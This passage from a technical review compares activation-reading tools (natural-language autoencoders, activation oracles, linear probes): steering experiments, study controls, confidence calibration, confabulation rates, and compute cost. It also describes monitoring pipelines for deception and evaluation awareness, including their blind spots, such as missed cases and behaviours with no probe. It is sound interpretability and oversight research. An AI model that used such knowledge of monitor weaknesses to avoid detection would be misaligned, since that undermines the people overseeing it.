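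When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

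The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely everywhere. The reward experiment avoids this problem, because changing "rewarded" to "penalized" adds no mention of odd numbers, which the model then gave more often. But whether Opus 4.6 gives even numbers in that experiment depends on details such as the size of the stated reward, and the setup apparently doesn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

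Both NLA tests provide good evidence that the reconstructor maps words to directions that influence the target. They provide less evidence about the verbalizer, which wrote the original description. An investigator could write "this poem will rhyme with rabbit" by hand, change one word and steer with the difference between the two reconstructions. If that worked equally well, the steering result would not show whether the verbalizer had read "rabbit" from the activation or guessed it from the word "carrot".

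### Controls for a sound study

To test individual answers, researchers can change one possible source at a time and check whether the answer changes with it. These are four such controls, applied to the question about Marta Nowak:

| Control | What the researchers do | Expected result if "Peru" came from the target |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | Ask the reader the question alone | The reader no longer answers "Peru" |
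| Shuffled activations | Supply activations from a prompt about someone else | The reader names the other person's country |
| Text only | Give the prompt and question to a model without activations | That model doesn't answer "Peru" |
| Mismatched knowledge | Train the target on documents that say Kenya | The reader answers "Kenya" |

Removing the activations is the cheapest control, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends making it standard, along with tasks that text inversion can't solve. It exposes answers that come from the question or from habits learned in training. But it also puts the reader in an unfamiliar situation, which may change its behaviour for other reasons, as perhaps happened with the censored topics. Shuffled activations are better in this respect, because the reader still receives its usual kind of input. Researchers can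 report the difference as they would report a classic probe's selectivity:

gain = accuracy with the right activations − accuracy with shuffled activations

Neither control can detect text inversion, because removing or shuffling the activations also takes away the text they contain. Detecting it requires the text-only control. For a fair comparison, the text-only model should have the same training in answering briefly and receive the text only up to the point where the activations were taken.

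A text-only model can still do worse than the reader for reasons unrelated to the target's knowledge, as LIT's results on the original PersonaQA show. Researchers can address this with mismatched knowledge, which means fine-tuning the target on facts that conflict with what the reader would guess. This takes the most work of the four, because each set of facts needs its own fine-tuned target. Fine-tuned facts may also be easier or harder to read from the activations than ordinary ones.

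When a reader fails such a test, researchers also need to check whether the activations contain the answer. They can do this by training a classic probe on the same activations and testing it on held-out examples. If the probe succeeds, the reader failed to extract information that was there, but if the probe also fails, the activations may not contain the answer.

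## Uncertainty, false statements and cost

Researchers can count a linear probe's errors directly. If the probe flags 10 of 1,000 harmless conversations, its false-positive rate is about 1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. If that rate is too high, they can raise the threshold. They can use the rate to estimate how many false alarms to expect on similar data, but it may not hold for a different kind of conversation.

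A natural-language answer has no score to threshold, and it can be partly true. In one example from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the target model was working out how many ways a set of plates can be arranged in a circle. The oracle answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", which is right about the arrangements but wrong about the letters. A grader who marks whole answers would count this as an error, while one who marks separate claims might give it half credit. Other answers were entirely wrong, such as one that mentioned eggs laid by two hens when the puzzle was about ice cubes in a frying pan.

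Vague answers cause a different problem, because they are rarely false. When asked what the model was uncertain about, the oracle often named the model's calculations, which fits almost any maths problem. A judge model rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. Training an oracle to be more specific can also produce more false statements. Bauer and colleagues saw hallucinations increase at first when they introduced their new training questions, which they attribute to the more specific claims. An oracle's error rate therefore means little without a measure of how specific its answers are.

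### Confidence in an oracle's answers

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low, because they are not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to estimate confidence in each answer. The tests used the secret-word task, where every answer is clearly right or wrong, and oracles for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Each method produced 6,000 answers per oracle, covering 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the target and three wordings of the question.

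They measured how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC. To find out whether the confidence can be read as a probability, they used the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by their confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a reader gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of those right. It gives the other half with 30% confidence and gets 40% right. Both gaps are 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. A reader that always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence would have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5, because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

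The ranges below cover the four oracles:

| Source of the confidence | Answers correct | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
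| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

The confidence score an oracle writes doesn't reliably show whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right 21.7% of the time, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.783. On Qwen3.6-27B, the score was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. The probabilities the oracle gives to five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", are more informative. The oracle therefore has some information about its own reliability that doesn't appear in the number it writes.

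In forced choice, the researchers compute the probability the oracle gives each of the 20 candidate words and take the highest, instead of having the oracle write an answer. This raises accuracy for all four oracles and more than doubles it for two. Of the most confident half of these answers, at least 90% are correct.

Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to competition between words. Almost every wrong free-text answer names none of the 20 candidates. The oracle instead outputs a generic word, such as "secret" or "password", or nothing, and the generic words take probability away from the right one. Forced choice picks the secret word in a third to a half of these cases. Even when none of 20 sampled answers contains the word, forced choice picks it about a quarter of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

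But forced choice, like a multi-class linear probe, needs a list of candidate answers. The oracle's confidence is therefore most reliable when it can only choose among answers that someone thought of in advance.

When the answer must be free text, agreement among repeated samples is the most dependable of the five methods. The best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, differs between oracles, but five secret words with known answers are enough to set it. Ten samples work nearly as well as twenty. Bauer and colleagues use agreement as a filter. On their version of the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least 80% of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. The correct answers that remained made up about 18% of all cases, so the filter discarded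 more than half of the correct answers.

Checking whether samples agree can't expose an error that the probe makes every time. The oracle that answered "the number 10" to every arithmetic problem might well have given that answer in all ten samples.

With enough labelled answers, researchers can also rescale the probability of a single written answer instead of sampling repeatedly. One such method, Platt scaling, fits a logistic regression to the scores and also works for linear probes. On Qwen3-8B, Platt scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.258 to 0.018 when the labelled and test answers concerned the same secret words, but the ECE was still 0.128 when the test used different words. Some words are much easier to read than others. With repeated sampling, the same oracle identified "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time. An auditor looking for an unknown secret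 always faces the harder case, because they have neither a list of candidates nor labelled examples of that secret. Torrielli and colleagues suggest using the confidence in that case only to decide which answers to check first.

The ranking of the methods was stable across the four oracles, but all four were trained with the original recipe, and every answer was a single word. We don't know how well agreement between samples works for longer answers, where two samples can share one claim and differ on another.

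### False claims in NLA descriptions

An NLA description contains many claims, so researchers have to check them one by one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that the input text could confirm or refute and judge each one. A substantial share of these claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat through training.

General claims were more reliable than specific ones. For a text about Korean history, a claim that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty is more likely to be true than a claim that it names a particular king, or a supposed quotation from it. Claims are also more likely to be true when they are repeated at nearby tokens. The reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims.

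In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. One judge model compared each claim in an NLA's description with the text before the activation. Another received only the description and answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense.

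| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up | Questions answered correctly from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

These descriptions are therefore useful for classifying the text even though they are mostly unsupported. In one example, the source gives a musician's stage name and then his real name. The description correctly indicates that the passage is about someone's real name, but it gives three different names, all wrong.

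The first column of figures includes both claims that the text contradicts and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. The second group could include correct descriptions of what the model is about to write. The rate of false statements is therefore lower than these figures, but Lek and colleagues don't report contradicted claims separately in this comparison.

When they trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. This conflicts with the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, but the two studies used different target models and definitions of a bad claim, so both may be right. Zhang and Turner's experiment, in which claims became less plausible during training, is closer to the rising trend.

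The descriptions also became more informative during the same training. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts that have opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much more likely a judge was to answer correctly when it read the right description instead of the other text's description. At first, a correct answer was about two to three times as likely with the right description, and within a few hundred training steps it was about three to eleven times as likely (the natural log of the ratio rose from about 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4).

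Lek and colleagues propose a different reward that might reduce the false claims. The usual NLA reward depends only on the average of all the activations that fit a description. If a description narrows four equally likely directions (up, down, left and right) to left or right, the average is still zero, so the best possible reconstruction is no closer than before. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. A noisy vector that could have come from either "up" or "right" is then easier to restore, because the description has excluded "up". They report that this keeps most of the gain in information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims. However, Flow-NLA still rewards any wording that helps predict the activation, which may include some false wording.

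### From text to a measurement

To compare models or set off an alarm, researchers have to convert the text into numbers. The simplest way is to avoid free text and take the difference between the reader's logits for "yes" and "no". This can reveal information missing from the written answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a sycophancy task, the written answers were right 50% of the time, which is chance level, but the logit difference had an AUROC of 0.83. They think this largely explains the poor sycophancy result in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. It can't be the whole explanation, because that study had already measured AUROC and found at most 0.60. Denamganaï describes another reader, StateWitness, which scores questions about deception by the margin between two forced choices.

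The logits still depend on the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw 10-point shifts in their question-answering readers from simple rewordings, such as asking whether the assistant gave an answer out of ethical concern instead of why it gave that answer. According to Bauer and colleagues, AUROC is less sensitive to wording than accuracy because a rewording that shifts every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

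Each choice of wording also gives researchers another chance to pick a favourable result. Donnelly and colleagues compared 18 oracle readouts of a single question. They asked it at three layers, with and without an instruction to answer in one word, and in two word orders, whose results they also averaged. In a fair test, researchers would choose a readout using one set of conversations and report its result on another.

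A second language model usually converts free-text answers into scores. It may grade an answer from 1 to 5 or extract a short phrase to compare with the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4.1 extract the hidden instruction from the oracle's conversational replies. The final score then includes the second model's errors as well as those of the model reading the activations.

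The measure of evaluation awareness by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which flags a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions refers to a test, shows how such errors accumulate. The grader has to make some fine distinctions. It counts a description of a "GPQA-style question" as awareness because GPQA is a known benchmark, but not a description of an Indian chemistry exam. If the chance of a false flag is p for each description and the errors are independent, the chance of a false flag for the transcript is

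1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

If a transcript counts as aware when any of its 50 descriptions says the model is aware of a test, and each description says this falsely 1% of the time, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% of transcripts from a model with no such awareness would still count as aware. Keeping that false-positive rate at 5% would require a rate of about 0.1% per description. Real errors are probably not independent, because tokens in the same response share a topic and a format. If all 50 descriptions were always wrong together, the false-positive rate for transcripts would stay at 1%.

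The researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, which is too few to establish an error rate of 0.1%. Even with no errors in 186, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. At that rate, 55% of transcripts would contain at least one error if errors were independent. The researchers also ran the whole procedure on ordinary transcripts, which is a better test.

A stricter rule would require at least two flagged descriptions. If each description has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, this lowers the false-positive rate for transcripts from 39% to 9%. The rule is also consistent with the finding that repeated claims are more reliable. But it would miss transcripts in which the model represents the test at only one of the sampled tokens.

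A linear probe applied at 50 tokens has the same problem if one high score is enough to flag the transcript. But researchers can, with little compute, record the highest score in each of many thousands of ordinary transcripts and set the threshold so that only 1% of those scores exceed it. Doing the same with an NLA requires generating 50 descriptions of about 500 tokens each for every transcript.

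### Computing cost

A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,000 operations. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Suppose a reader with 8 billion parameters receives one activation in a prompt of 50 tokens and writes an answer of 20:

2 × 8 billion × 70 = 1.12 trillion operations

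The reader uses about 137 million times as many operations as the linear probe. A target model of the same size as the reader uses 16 billion operations to process one token. The probe adds almost nothing to this, while the reader adds 70 times as much. These figures leave out the operations for attention between tokens, and actual running times also depend on the hardware.

A reader uses less compute per activation when it reads several at once. With 50 activations, a 20-token question and a 20-token answer, it processes 90 tokens and needs about 1.8 times as many operations as the target used on those 50 tokens. Reading more activations can also improve the answer. When Bauer and colleagues tested how well the oracle could explain why the target was about to change course, its average grade rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with 50. Repeated sampling increases the compute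 again, because the reader has to generate a separate answer for each of the 20 samples.

NLAs take more compute because each description covers a single activation and is about 500 tokens long. For an 8-billion-parameter model, generating one description takes 8 trillion operations. The 50 descriptions used to check one transcript for evaluation awareness would take 400 trillion operations, 25 times as many as the target model uses to write a 1,000-token response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs infeasible for reading every token during the training of a production model. They find it impractical to describe more than about 10,000 tokens, even for a single transcript.

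The methods also differ in how much computation training takes. The main phase of training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Torrielli and colleagues trained their oracle for Qwen3.6-27B in about 36 hours on one B200. The B200 is faster, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but the oracle clearly took much less computation. Fitting a linear probe to saved activations takes little computation, and most of the effort usually goes into obtaining labelled examples.

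Auditors often receive a fine-tuned version of a model that already has a verbalizer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new verbalizer for each version would cost more than the audit, and applies the original unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw verbalizers transfer well between fine-tuned versions, though they did not study this carefully.

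### Using both kinds of probe

Because open-ended probes take more compute, it may make sense to run a low-compute probe on every activation and an open-ended one only on selected cases. If the 8-billion-parameter reader above examines 1% of activations one at a time, it adds an average of 11.2 billion operations per activation, still 70% of what the target model uses. At 0.1%, this falls to 7%. The low-compute probe therefore has to be quite selective.

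Suppose 100 of a million monitored conversations contain the target behaviour. A linear probe with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 80 of these and about 10,000 harmless conversations. A reader then examines the flagged conversations and flags 90% of the true cases and 10% of the harmless ones, which leaves 72 true cases and about 1,000 false alarms. The share of true cases among the flagged conversations rises from 0.8% to 6.7%, and the reader runs on about 10,000 conversations instead of a million.

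These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the reader is as accurate on flagged conversations as on others, which may be false because both tools read the same activations. A conversation that is merely about deception can set off a lie probe, and could mislead a reader in the same way. A language model that reads the text would be a more independent check. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in roughly this way. Their tests support using an expensive model for uncertain cases, but they don't show that an activation reader would work as well.

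The reader also never receives the 20 true cases that the probe missed, or cases of behaviours for which nobody has built a probe. Running the reader on a random sample of conversations would help with common behaviours, but a sample of 1,000 has only about a one in ten chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 100 of a million conversations. Auditors can do better by choosing conversations in which the model did something odd, such as the Russian reply to an English message.

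When a reader suggests a new behaviour, researchers can collect labelled examples, train a linear probe for it and measure the probe's false-positive rate. The labels should come from something other than the reader's answers, or the probe may learn to reproduce the reader's mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest training the NLA's reconstructor to turn a written description directly into a probe. This could remove the need for labelled examples in training, but researchers would still need some labelled examples to set the threshold.
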